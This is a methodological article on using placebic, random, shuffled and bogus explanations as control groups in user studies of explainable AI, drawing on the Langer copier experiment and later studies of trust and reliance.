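# Placebo and random-explanation controls in user studies of explainable AI

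## Why the presence of an explanation must be separated from its content

Explainable AI is research on making the output of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. Much of it concerns cases where a person must decide something, such as whether to grant a loan or whether a scan shows a tumour, and an AI system offers advice that the person can follow or reject. The advice may come with an explanation of why the system gave this output and not another.

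Explanations come in a few common formats. For text, the system may highlight the words that most influenced its output, such as "disappointing" and "refund" in a review it classifies as negative. For images, it may overlay a heatmap whose colour is strongest where the pixels mattered most. For data in columns (age, income, past defaults), the usual choice is a bar chart of feature importance, in which the length of each bar shows how much that input influenced the output. An explanation can also be a sentence, such as "The system advises against this loan because the income is low for the amount."

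An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what drove the AI's output; some authors call this correctness or fidelity. Its plausibility is how reasonable it seems to the person reading it. A heatmap that highlights a tumour is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the system responded to a hospital's label in the corner of the scan. Users can judge whether an explanation is plausible but usually have no way to check its faithfulness.

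Researchers who test explanations on people also distinguish reported trust, which is how much users say they trust a system, usually on rating scales, from reliance, which is how they act on the AI's advice.

The simplest test of an AI's explanations compares two groups of users, one that sees only the AI's advice and one that also sees an explanation. If the second group follows the advice more often, they may have learned something from the explanation. Or they may have barely read it and thought the system more competent because it offered reasons. A two-group study can't distinguish these possibilities. The standard remedy, which goes back to a 1970s experiment unrelated to computers, is to add a third group that sees an explanation with no useful content.

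### The copying-machine experiment

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied how closely people attend to the content of an everyday request. In a university library in New York, an experimenter approached people about to use the copying machine and asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages to copy. Some people heard only "May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard "because I'm in a rush". A third group instead heard "because I have to make copies", which has the form of a reason but gives the listener no new information, since anyone who wants the copier has copies to make. Langer and colleagues called this "placebic" information.

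The empty reason helps distinguish between two accounts of behaviour. If people process what they hear, the empty reason should work no better than no reason, because it adds no information. If people instead agree out of habit whenever a request comes with something shaped like a reason, the empty reason should work as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues expected people to follow the habit for small favours and to process the request for large ones. They counted a favour as small when the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and as large when the experimenter had more.

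| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for the small favour but had no effect for the large one. Only the real reason seemed to help with the large favour, though that gain was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Another experiment in the same paper varied the form of a request while keeping its content equally senseless. Langer and colleagues sent 40 secretaries a memo whose only instruction was to return it to a room that did not exist. When the memo took the form most common in that office, an unsigned request, 90% sent it back, compared with 60% for the less familiar forms.

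### Replications and criticisms

In the copier study, people turned down half of the requests that gave the empty reason, and 76% when the favour was large. Retellings of this famous result tend to leave out the second row of the table. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Generalization and truth* (2009), traced one such case to the economist and psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people accepted almost any statement with the general form of an explanation.

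The numbers are also small. Five people make the difference between 9 of 15 and 14 of 15. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, put that gain of 33 percentage points at just over two standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Across both sizes of favour, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, a gain of 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. The theory depends on the claim that empty reasons work for small favours and fail for large ones. Gelman estimates this contrast between the rows at 33 points with a standard error of 19, which is weak evidence.

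The design also has problems. The man who ran half the sessions knew the hypotheses. The size of the favour also depended partly on how many pages the person at the machine was carrying, so the "small favour" group had people with big copying jobs, who may have differed from the others in status or time pressure.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, knew of only one published direct replication, a successful one by Key and colleagues in 2009. The empty reason raised compliance by 0.67 standard deviations and the real reason by 0.69, though Key and colleagues had to exclude 34 of their 163 participants. Looser replications gave smaller effects, between about 0.15 and 0.43. Heino and colleagues then sent 280 Finnish students daily text messages reminding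 them to wear an activity monitor, with or without a reason. The reasons made no detectable difference to wearing time. This is evidence against the general idea that adding "because" gets people to comply, but the trial used only real reasons, so it did not test the effect of empty ones.

Valerie Folkes challenged the interpretation more directly in four studies published as *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). At the copier, fewer people let someone go first when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". Listeners acting out of habit should treat these alike, since both have the form of a reason, so these listeners evidently took in the content. Two of Folkes's studies also compared such reasons with the original requests, and neither reproduced the original result. Langer and colleagues replied, in a passage that Gelman quotes, that "People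 are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." That position is defensible but much weaker than the popular version. They had already conceded in 1978 that their subjects may have been thinking about something other than the reason.

So the copier experiment is poor evidence that people respond to explanations without reading them. Its design has held up better than its finding, because including a group that gets the form of a reason without the information lets researchers test whether people respond to the form alone.

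### From two groups to three

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) brought the design to AI with a small study of a nutrition app. The AI's advice replaces the request, and the user's trust or reliance replaces compliance. The third group gets a sham explanation, which is presented as real but carries no information about why the AI gave its output. The type closest to the copier line is a placebic explanation, a sentence that has the form of a reason but gives the user no new information, such as "because the algorithm calculated it". Random highlights or an explanation taken from another case can also serve as sham explanations.

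Write *none*, *sham* and *real* for the average result in each group, on whatever scale the study uses. Then

real − none = (sham − none) + (real − sham)

The presence effect is the difference in outcomes between a group given sham explanations and a group given none. The content effect is the difference between a group given real explanations and a group given sham ones. A two-group study that compares real explanations with none measures only the sum of these effects.

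Take some invented numbers. Three hundred loan officers, a hundred to a group, judge applications with an AI's advice, and the researcher records how often each officer's final answer matches the AI's. With no explanation the officers agree with the AI in 60% of cases, and with real explanations in 72%. A two-group study would stop there and report that explanations raise agreement by 12 points. Now add the sham group. If it agrees in 69% of cases, presence accounts for 9 of the 12 points and content for 3. If it agrees in 61%, presence accounts for 1 and content for 11. The headline figure is the same in both cases, but in the first one the developers could have shown almost any text and got most of the effect. (Whether more agreement is a good thing depends on how often the AI is right.)

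The copier figures can be divided the same way. For the small favour, a real reason raised agreement by 34 points, of which 33 came from the presence of a reason and 1 from its content. For the large favour, a real reason raised agreement by 18 points, all from its content.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) shows that the split between the effects of an explanation's presence and its content can depend on the outcome measured. Participants classified the size of a prediction model's error. Everyone saw the input data and a numerical breakdown of each input's influence. One group saw nothing more, a second also saw an explanation that a language model had written for that case, and a third saw one written for a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no text, 45.8% with text from another case and 47.9% with the real text, differences well within chance. Average confidence was 3.81, 3.90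 and 3.95 respectively, so text from another case accounted for about two thirds of the small rise. Real text raised confidence significantly over no text (p = .002), but the effect of text from another case fell just short of significance (p = .051), and confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of text.

The presence of an explanation does not always have a measurable effect. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people who got useful explanations from an AI agent while working on a puzzle scored significantly higher than people who got placebic ones, yet the two groups were about equally satisfied. The placebic group was also not significantly more satisfied than the group that got no explanation, so the study does not firmly support the idea that presence alone raises satisfaction.

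The equation holds for any three numbers because the sham term cancels, so it cannot be used to check whether the sham was a good one. If random highlights happen to land on informative words, the sham group learns something, which raises the presence effect and lowers the content effect by the same amount. Treating the two brackets as separate causes also assumes that the mere presence of an explanation has the same effect in the real group as in the sham group. This may be false, because people may keep reading explanations if the earlier ones seemed sensible and stop looking if they seemed empty.

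The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends a baseline without explanations. For studies that compare explanations, it also recommends a baseline with other explanations, such as random ones. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that few researchers include a placebic group.

### Where the comparison with a drug placebo fails

Placebic explanations are comparable, up to a point, to placebos in drug trials. A patient who takes a pill may improve because of its active compound, or because of the attention and expectation of relief that come with treatment. Trial designers therefore give another group an identical-looking pill without the compound. Both groups have the same expectations, so the designers can attribute a difference between them to the compound. Placebic explanations are meant to let researchers isolate the effect of an explanation's information in the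 same way.

An explanation cannot be inert in the way a sugar pill is. A chemist can confirm that the pill lacks the drug before any patient swallows it, and the drug acts on the body whatever the patient believes. Real and sham explanations both work only when someone reads them, so even an empty explanation is a message from which readers draw conclusions. A user who reads "because the algorithm calculated it" may feel reassured, or may suspect that the designers are hiding something. Some users will notice that the sentence is empty, and then the real and sham groups no longer have the same expectations.

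This may have happened at the copier. Liberman suggests that "because I have to make copies" sounded so oddly self-absorbed that people may have granted the small favour out of pity, bemusement or reluctance to argue. On that reading, the 93% who agreed did so because they noticed a strange remark, not because they weren't listening.

The effect of an empty explanation can also depend on who gives it. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes a study in which placebic explanations made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. An empty explanation can also do harm. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 60-person experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2019), in which meaningless explanations made it harder for users to perceive how well the system performed.

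When a sham explanation lowers agreement with the AI, comparing real explanations only with the sham overstates how much they raise agreement compared with no explanation. In the loan officer example, agreement was 60% with no explanation and 72% with real ones. If the sham puts officers off so much that agreement drops to 52%, the presence effect is −8 points and the content effect is +20. A researcher who had run only the real and sham groups would report a 20-point gain from the content of the explanations, although agreement was only 12 points higher with real explanations than with none.

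## Choosing the comparison groups

A researcher can avoid that kind of misleading headline by deciding, before recruiting anyone, which question the study has to answer, because the question determines which groups to compare. A bank deciding whether to add explanations to its loan software wants to know how its officers perform with and without them, so it needs a group that sees only the AI's advice. Someone who has invented a method for generating explanations and wants to know whether their content helps needs a group that sees sham explanations.

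| Question | Groups to compare | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Should we ship this explanation? | Real explanation; AI advice without explanation | Presence and content effects together |
| Does the explanation's content help? | Real explanation; sham explanation | Content effect |
| Does showing any explanation change what users do? | Sham explanation; AI advice without explanation | Presence effect |
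| Does the AI help at all? | AI advice without explanation; no AI | Effect of the advice |
| How much could a perfect explanation help? | Fully correct explanation; AI advice without explanation | The gain open to a better method |
| Is our method better than a rival's? | Real explanations from each method | Which one is better, but not whether either helps |

Another invented example shows why the "no AI" and "fully correct" rows matter. Loan officers judge 70% of applications correctly when working alone, 78% with the AI's advice, and still 78% when a sham explanation accompanies the advice. Their accuracy rises to 79% with the method's real explanations and to 86% with fully correct ones. A vendor who compares officers working alone with officers using the whole system will report a gain of 9 points, but 8 of those come from the advice and only 1 from the explanations. Fully correct explanations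 add 8 points to the advice alone, so explanations can help with this task, but this method's explanations provide little of that benefit.

Some user studies can't separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of the AI itself. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and similar highlights for image classifiers. Müller had to leave out the studies in which people searched images for a target, because their designs had this problem. The choice of baseline can also change the overall conclusion about whether explanations help. Müller cites an earlier review by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that people given AI with explanations did better than people working unaided, but not better than people given AI without explanations.

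A study can include several of these groups. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) describes an experiment by Lai and colleagues on spotting deceptive text. Some participants worked alone, some saw explanations without the AI's prediction, some saw the prediction without explanations, and some saw both.

Researchers who include a "fully correct" group must decide what counts as correct. An explanation can be perfectly faithful to the AI, which is feasible when the AI is a simple formula, or it can be correct about the case, like a radiologist's outline of a tumour. The difference matters most when the AI is wrong, because a faithful explanation may expose the mistake, while a sensible-looking human explanation may lead people to accept it. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) collected 156 explanations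 from 40 people for answers to questions about a text. They then showed human and machine explanations to 136 other people, using an AI that was right half the time. Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine's, but those who rated their explanations as more helpful tended to perform worse. Researchers therefore can't safely use human explanations to estimate how much the best possible explanations would help.

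The researchers wrote the "real" explanations by hand in both *Beyond Satisfaction*, where people learned to choose the best age to claim a US Social Security pension, and the chess study *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. These experiments show what a good explanation can teach, but they don't test any method for generating explanations automatically.

The comparison groups should differ only in the thing under study. In their nutrition app study, Eiband and colleagues told the real-explanation group, but not the placebic group, how certain the system was. The four people in the real-explanation group who accepted a salad they did not want said they did so because of the high certainty. They might have accepted it just as readily if they had seen a confidence figure without any reasons. *Quality Without Usefulness* avoided this problem by giving every group the same data and varying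 only the written text.

### The case for a sham group

Eiband and colleagues brought the argument to explainable AI in 2019. They proposed using a placebic baseline alongside the usual no-explanation group or in its place.

Kosch and colleagues (2022) set out the same logic for new technology in general. They treat an improvement over having no system as only a "potential placebo effect" until the system also outperforms a sham system that users believe has the same function. In a study of explanations, only the explanation is fake, and the AI's advice is real.

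Advocates of sham groups differ on how the mere presence of an explanation might affect people. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, think people are favourably disposed towards explanations, and suggest non-informative or random ones as a baseline to counteract this. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) focuses on effort instead. Its participants studied images alongside an AI's outputs to learn how the AI behaves, and an explanation might simply have made them more engaged in the task. Goodwill should raise agreement with the AI whether it is right or wrong, while engagement should raise accuracy. A researcher with a good sham group doesn't have to know which account is true, because either effect should appear in both the sham group and the real one.

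*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* recommends random explanations only for studies that compare several methods, and it puts more emphasis on including a no-explanation group in those studies. If researchers only compare methods with each other, one will always come out best, but readers can't tell whether it was useful.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* makes the strongest objection to comparing an explanation with no explanation. It calls the comparison inherently flawed because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will raise satisfaction. The paper's own satisfaction ratings did not support this prediction, but the case for a sham group doesn't depend on it. The effect of simply having an explanation seems to vary from study to study, so researchers have to measure it each time and can't subtract a fixed amount from every result.

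### Which baselines researchers use

The standard comparison group receives no explanation. Mohseni and colleagues found such a group in most of the designs they reviewed. In Müller's review, 47 of the 68 studies (69%) compared heatmaps with a no-explanation baseline, though the figure is 56% in another passage. Müller excluded studies without a control condition, so the share among all published studies is probably lower.

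Sham groups are much rarer. Müller cites three publications that compared real highlights with randomly chosen image areas, and another three that used highlights a program computed from the image without using the AI. Ma's survey, which covers work up to May 2022, cites nine papers as examples of no-explanation baselines and three as examples of random or non-informative ones. These are not full counts, but the proportion fits the other evidence. As late as December 2025, *Beyond Satisfaction* listed only six earlier works by other researchers on placebic or meaningless explanations.

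Inconsistent use of comparison groups makes it hard to combine results across studies. Pafla and colleagues describe a meta-review (apparently the one by Schemmer and colleagues) in which only nine studies among hundreds were suitable, partly because so few had measured how people perform without AI. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* reports that about half of the papers it examined on trust found that explanations increased it. Some of those papers compared real explanations with none and others with random ones, so the tally mixes the total effect of giving an explanation with the effect of its content.

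### Objections to sham groups

Developers almost always choose between showing a real explanation and showing none. If explanations raise accuracy by 5 points, users benefit equally whether the gain comes from the content or from the mere presence of an explanation. A study meant to guide a product therefore has good reason to keep its no-explanation group even if it adds a sham-explanation group. The sham group can still help developers decide what to work on next, since improving the content further may be wasted effort if presence accounts for the whole gain. Gains from presence are also limited, because a sham explanation can make users more compliant or more careful but reveals nothing about the AI's reasoning that would help them decide which advice to reject, so they must catch any errors on their own.

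Real products might also use placebic explanations. Eiband and colleagues suggest that a system could show new users a placebic explanation until it has enough data for a real one. They also quote the AI researcher Adrian Weller, who worries that companies might use empty explanations to soothe people.

A more serious problem is that a sham explanation, unlike a sugar pill, can annoy or distract people. Sometimes the interface causes this. In the chess study, the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, so players without explanations could move faster. The researchers suspect that explanations failed to raise satisfaction because this annoyed players. The best safeguard is to keep the no-explanation group, because comparing it with the sham group shows whether the sham helped or hurt on average. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, participants with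 uninformative highlights scored about 5% lower than the no-explanation group on one set of images, 2% higher on another and 6% lower on the third. An average difference near zero may still hide a sham that reassures some users and distracts others.

*Beyond Satisfaction* shows how much can depend on having both groups. People who had received real explanations made significantly smaller errors on the final test than people who had received placebic ones (p = .0025), but not significantly smaller errors than people who had received none (p = .073). With only a sham group, the researchers could have announced a clear success. With only a no-explanation group, they would have had an inconclusive result on the same measure. (On the bonus payments, which they calculated from the same answers, real explanations beat both.)

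The measured effect of an explanation's content can also depend on which sham it is compared with, so "the" content effect is a slightly misleading phrase. For example, a program can highlight whatever stands out to the eye, such as a bright object on a dark background, using the image alone. These highlights are a sham for someone trying to predict the AI's output, and Müller reports that they made people worse at this than no explanation did. But they may be a useful hint when the task is to name the object in the picture, and in one study of that task the AI's real heatmaps did no better than these highlights. Whether an explanation is uninformative therefore depends partly on the task.

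Researchers should choose a sham explanation based on the rival account they want to rule out. A sentence with no information tests whether people respond to anything phrased as a reason. Random highlights test whether they respond to the look of the display, and an explanation shuffled in from another case tests whether fluent, well-made text is enough to produce the effect. Researchers should then report the effect of an explanation's content relative to the sham they used. The evidence is stronger if two different shams give similar results.

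Each extra group also requires more participants, and the difference between real and sham explanations may be small enough that detecting it takes many. Researchers can ease this burden by making the groups unequal in size. *Quality Without Usefulness* collected 240 responses for each kind of text and only 120 without text. If there is money for just two groups, researchers should use the table at the start of this section to choose them. A team that only wants to know whether to ship the explanations can reasonably leave out the sham group, provided it doesn't attribute the result to their content.

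A random explanation is a weak baseline. Müller calls chance, which includes both randomly chosen image areas and random guessing, perhaps the weakest baseline of all, yet some real methods have failed to beat it. Heatmaps beat random image areas in two of the studies Müller cites but not in a third. Of the studies that compared people's performance with random guessing, none found that heatmaps beat it in every condition tested. A sham group can therefore help expose an explanation that conveys nothing, but it is much less useful for showing that an explanation is worth having.

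For that purpose researchers need a stronger alternative, preferably one that is easy to produce and that developers could show instead. The AI's confidence score is an obvious candidate. Adding heatmaps to it has improved performance in some studies, made no difference in others and worsened it in at least one. Similar examples from the AI's training data are another candidate, and heatmaps performed worse than such examples in most of the comparisons Müller collected.

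### One kind of explanation per person, or several

In a between-subjects design each participant sees one condition, such as sham explanations, while in a within-subjects design each participant sees several. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* found that just over 55% of the studies it examined were between-subjects, about 30% were within-subjects, and the rest mixed the two. Mixed designs were more common among the heatmap studies, of which Müller classed 48% as mixed, 22% as between-subjects and 22% as within-subjects.

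Within-subjects designs need fewer people because they compare each person with themselves, which removes the effect of differences in skill between people. This matters most when participants are scarce. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* mentions one such study with fourteen medical professionals and another with five radiologists.

In a placebo test, though, showing the same person both real and sham explanations can distort the comparison. A loan officer who has read "the income is low for the amount" in ten cases, and then reads "because the algorithm calculated it", is likely to notice that the specific reason is missing. The officer may start to distrust the sham, which makes the content effect look larger than it would be for someone who had only seen shams. Learning can have the opposite effect. If the real explanations taught the officer that the AI gives a lot of weight to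 income, the officer still knows this during the sham cases, which makes the content effect look smaller. Varying the order of the conditions across participants balances simple effects of practice and fatigue, but it does not undo the influence of having already seen real explanations. Researchers can check for the problem by analysing only the first condition that each person saw, but this loses most of the savings in participants.

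A little evidence suggests that the choice of design changes results. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* lists a study of perceived fairness in which explanations had no significant effect when each participant saw one condition but a significant effect when participants saw several. Seeing several conditions may have drawn participants' attention to differences they would otherwise have missed. But within-subjects designs also detect small effects more easily, which could explain the result instead.

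Researchers who use sham explanations have mostly assigned each participant to only one condition. Eiband and colleagues did this, following the copier experiment, and so did the pension and chess studies. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* reports using this design to avoid confounds.

*CoAX* (2026), a study of how people reason with explanations, used a careful within-subjects design with no sham explanation. The three conditions were no explanation and two styles of feature-based explanation. Each participant saw only two of them, to limit fatigue, in separate sessions of ten trials, to limit confusion. In each trial, participants first predicted the AI's output without an explanation, a test called forward simulation. In the sessions with explanations, they then predicted it again with the explanation in view. A researcher measuring improvement between the two predictions would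 need to account for the benefit of seeing the case a second time. A separate group given a sham explanation before its second prediction could provide that control.

A mixed design often suits placebo tests best. The researcher assigns each participant to one kind of explanation, so nobody can compare a real explanation with a sham one. Factors that don't reveal the sham, such as whether the AI's advice is right or wrong, vary within each participant, so everyone provides data on both right and wrong advice.

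A within-subjects design is a natural choice for a detection test, because the researcher wants participants to compare real and sham explanations. Participants see both kinds together and try to say which are real, or rate them without knowing that some are fake. If people can't pick out the real explanations, they are less likely to notice when a system starts giving them bad ones. They may still learn from the content, though. Participants in *Beyond Satisfaction* rated real and placebic explanations as equally satisfying, although they had learned more from the real ones.

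## Building an uninformative explanation

A sham explanation can reveal nothing about the AI and still help people with the task. If a program highlights random words in a hotel review and happens to pick "refund", the reader may notice a good clue that the guest was unhappy. A researcher therefore has to consider what people could learn from the sham about the right answer as well as about the AI.

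Apart from being uninformative, the sham explanation should resemble the real one as closely as possible. No method produces a sham that matches in every other respect, so the choice of method depends on the research question.

| Kind | What it holds fixed | What it removes | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebic sentence | Sentence form, fluency, and length if the writer takes care | Specific reasons, and most of the relevance to the case | Do people respond to anything phrased as a reason? |
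| Random highlights or weights | Format, amount of emphasis, the case's own words or inputs | The link between emphasis and importance | Does it matter what the display emphasises? |
| Shuffled explanation | Format, fluency, average length | The fit between explanation and case | Does the explanation have to be about this case? |
| Bogus text | Fluency, relevance to the case, support for the AI's output | Any connection to how the AI produced the output | Is plausible text enough? |
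| Displaced explanation | Format, look, part of the real content | A set share of the accuracy | How accurate must an explanation be? |

A displaced explanation is not strictly a sham, since some real information survives.

### Placebic sentences

Researchers write a placebic sentence by phrasing something the user already knows as a reason. The sentence can be a tautology, a restatement of facts on the screen, or an off-topic remark. *Beyond Satisfaction* mostly used restatements. After each practice scenario, all participants saw the best age for the people in it to claim their pensions, and two of the three groups also got a comment from an AI agent. For a single person who should wait until 70, the real comment was that people with long lifespans gain from the higher monthly payments that come with waiting. The placebic comment was that filing at 70 brings the most benefits in the long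 run, which only restated the answer participants had just seen.

Placebic and real explanations can easily differ in length. For that single person, the placebic comment had 14 words and the real one 16, but for a couple with short lifespans, the placebic comment had 33 and the real one 19. Participants had seven and a half minutes for ten scenarios, so the longer placebic comment may have left them less time for the task. Researchers can avoid this by writing each placebic sentence next to its real counterpart and keeping the word counts close.

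Restatements can also reveal information. One placebic comment was that each spouse's benefit amount, age and lifespan together determine the best time to file. This was harmless because all three were already in a table on the screen. In a loan task, however, the sentence "the recommendation depends on income and past defaults" would tell officers which inputs the AI uses, so it would not be placebic.

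Repetition is another problem, because someone who reads "because the algorithm calculated it" under 20 loan applications in a row will probably notice that it never changes. A pool of differently worded sentences helps, but the researcher should assign them at random so that no wording goes with a particular kind of case.

A real explanation mentions facts about the case and sounds specific, while a placebic one usually sounds vague. If the real explanations do better, people may have responded to the specific detail, whether or not it was true. Testing this requires a sham explanation that is specific but wrong, such as a random or shuffled one. *Beyond Satisfaction* treats random, misleading and false explanations as a separate category that is generally unsuitable as a baseline. A misleading baseline can make the real explanation look better than it is, but a no-explanation group would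 reveal this. There is also no obvious way to make a placebic heatmap.

### Random highlights and random weights

For highlighted text, the researcher counts how many words the real method highlights in each text, then highlights the same number at random in the same colours. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, built their random heatmap this way. *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023) instead gave every word a random score and displayed the scores in the same shades of blue as the real methods. The result may look different from a real explanation, because real methods often give high scores to a few words and almost nothing to the rest, while scores drawn evenly between 0 and 1 would colour the whole text. Randomly shuffling the real scores among the words of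 each text avoids this by keeping the same mix of dark and pale shades.

Random highlights are rarely completely wrong. Take a review of 120 words, 10 of which truly mattered to the AI, and highlight 10 words at random. Each highlighted word has a 10 in 120 chance of being important, so the expected overlap is

10 × 10 / 120 ≈ 0.83 words.

That is an average, and about 40% of such reviews would have no important word highlighted, another 40% would have one, and 20% would have two or more. If the benefit of highlights were proportional to the number of important words they included, the sham group would get about 8% of the full benefit, and the study would underestimate the content effect by about 8%.

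An 8% loss is tolerable, but the overlap rises quickly as texts get shorter. The film reviews in *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* had between 32 and 50 words. Ten random highlights would catch, on average, 2 of the 10 most important words in a 50-word text and just over 3 in a 32-word text, where the "uninformative" group would see nearly a third of the real explanation.

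Words highlighted at random can include some of the important ones. It's usually better to keep the draw random, highlight fewer words or use longer texts, and report the average overlap than to exclude the important words from the draw. Excluding them brings the overlap to zero, but the highlights then systematically avoid the important words, so an attentive participant could learn to look at whatever isn't highlighted.

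Random draws also pick many words like "the" and "of", which real explanations may rarely highlight. Participants who see "of" in dark blue will suspect something is wrong. Drawing only from nouns, verbs and adjectives makes the sham more convincing but also more useful, since these words are more likely to help a reader judge the review. I expect no setting to solve both problems, so a researcher has to decide which matters more for the task.

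For bar charts, the researcher generates random weights, commonly from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. In its symmetric form, every input is equally likely to get a long bar. The shape of the chart can still reveal that it is fake. With seven bars and every parameter of the distribution set to 1, the longest bar averages 37% of the total. If the real method typically gives 60% to its top input, its charts will look more decisive than the random ones. Real weights may also be negative, in which case the researcher would have to add signs at random. Shuffling the real weights among the inputs avoids both problems.

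Random pixels don't work as well for images because they look like television static. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* avoided this by highlighting the parts of the image that stand out to the eye, which gives a natural-looking heatmap.

### Shuffled explanations

To make shuffled explanations, the researcher generates real explanations for all the cases and then reassigns them to different cases. Each one has the right style and vocabulary because it was genuine for another case, and no extra writing is needed.

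An ordinary shuffle will often leave a case with its own explanation. On average, one item stays in place however long the list is, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. In a study with 20 cases, one item in place means that 5% of the sham explanations are real. A derangement avoids this because it is a shuffle in which no item keeps its place. Explanations A, B, C and D could go to the four cases in the order B, D, A, C, but not in the order B, A, C, D, because C and D would stay where they were. The easiest method is to shuffle and repeat until nothing is in its original place, which takes fewer than three attempts on average. *Quality Without Usefulness*, which used language models in place of human readers, assigned its texts with a derangement.

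A derangement gives each case an explanation from a different case, but that explanation may still be true of its new case. If 8 of 20 loan applicants have low incomes, many of them will receive one another's explanations, and "the income is low for the amount" will still be true. The researcher should count how many of the reassigned explanations are true of their new cases.

The opposite problem, an explanation that contradicts the AI's recommendation, is more visible. If the AI recommends approving 10 of the 20 loans and refusing the other 10, and each loan gets an explanation drawn at random from the other 19, about 53% of the explanations (10/19) will come from a loan with the opposite recommendation. An officer may read "Approve" above a paragraph about the applicant's low income and poor repayment record. Officers who notice this may lose faith in the AI and follow it less, which makes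 the real explanations look better by comparison.

The more often explanations reveal the output they belong to, the more often the contradiction will be visible. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to guess the answer to a question from the explanation alone. With explanations written by people, the model guessed correctly about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and about 97% of the time on a set of sentence pairs. If loan explanations reveal their recommendation as reliably, nearly all of the mismatched half will visibly contradict the advice.

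Shuffling within a class avoids this by giving each applicant an explanation from another applicant who got the same decision. But the explanation now contains information about the class. In a forward simulation test, where participants predict the AI's output without seeing it, "the income is low" would give them the answer. The problem is smaller when the AI's advice is already on the screen, but officers can still learn over many cases that refusals go with low incomes, which is real information about the AI. A within-class shuffle is therefore better for testing whether an explanation has to fit the particular case than for testing whether explanations teach people how the AI works in general, which it does poorly.

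Removing the direction of each reason is sometimes a good compromise. An explanation that lists "income, past defaults, loan amount" without indicating whether each counted for or against the applicant can accompany either an approval or a rejection without contradicting it. Lai and Tan left the direction of the word weights out of their real heatmaps for a related reason, to avoid revealing the AI's answer. If the placebo omits direction, the real explanations must omit it too, so the study tests a weaker explanation than the one developers might ship.

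An explanation taken from another case can also contain details that don't match the current one. If it mentions an income of $31,000 and the application on the screen shows $90,000, the officer will know that it is about someone else. One fix is to shuffle which inputs the explanation mentions and fill in the values from the current case. Highlighted words can't be moved to another text unless both texts contain them, so highlighting random words is usually better for that kind of explanation.

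### Bogus text

A bogus explanation is a plausible account written to fit the AI's output, with no connection to how the AI produced it. Of the sham explanations, it most closely resembles a real written one, because it is fluent, is about the right case and supports the AI's advice. It is also the most likely to contain useful information by accident.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), participants judged whether old songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, with advice from a made-up AI that supposedly knew each song's artist, country and lyrics. The researchers first gave ChatGPT these details and a prediction and asked it to explain the prediction. The explanations often included actual knowledge on which a real AI could have based its answer. The researchers worried that such explanations would be too plausible, with nothing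 to hint that they were unfaithful.

They therefore picked a random line from each song's lyrics and told ChatGPT that it had influenced the prediction most. The prompt told ChatGPT to act as an AI that predicts winners and losers, gave it the song, the lyrics, the prediction and the chosen line, and asked for an explanation in ordinary language. In one Austrian song, the line was about having thought it was already too late. ChatGPT interpreted this as a sign of determination and perseverance and concluded that the song would be a hit.

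The researchers generated a text for both outcomes of every song because the made-up AI's prediction depended on the participant's first choice. Other researchers could do the same even when their design doesn't require it, since having both texts allows a good test of whether they are uninformative. They would show people the "winner" and "loser" texts for the same song, without the AI's advice, and ask which is right. If people do better than chance, the language model has put real evidence into the correct text.

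Despite the random line, ChatGPT could still add a real reason next to the random one, because it had the title, the singer and the full lyrics. It also added claims that the supposed AI could not have known to be true. The text about the Austrian song praised the singer's emotive delivery and the upbeat tempo, though the AI supposedly had no access to the music. No participant remarked on this kind of mistake, but an attentive one could have realized from it that the explanation was a sham. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of plausible text should therefore remove such claims.

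### Displacing a real explanation by a set amount

The methods so far produce an explanation that is either real or empty. A researcher may instead want to know how much accuracy an explanation can lose before people do worse. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with heatmaps that highlighted part of a line chart. Each chart had 200 points, and a peak or valley 30 points wide determined its class. They moved the highlight sideways, in a random direction, so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it still covered the right region. At 55%, the shift was 13 or 14 points. They applied the same noise and smoothing process to all the heatmaps so they looked alike.

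Even the 55% version is far more informative than a sham, because a highlight placed at random on such a chart would overlap the right region by only about a sixth on average. Moving the highlight until the overlap is zero would still leave it informative, because it would sit right beside the true region and participants could learn to look next to it.

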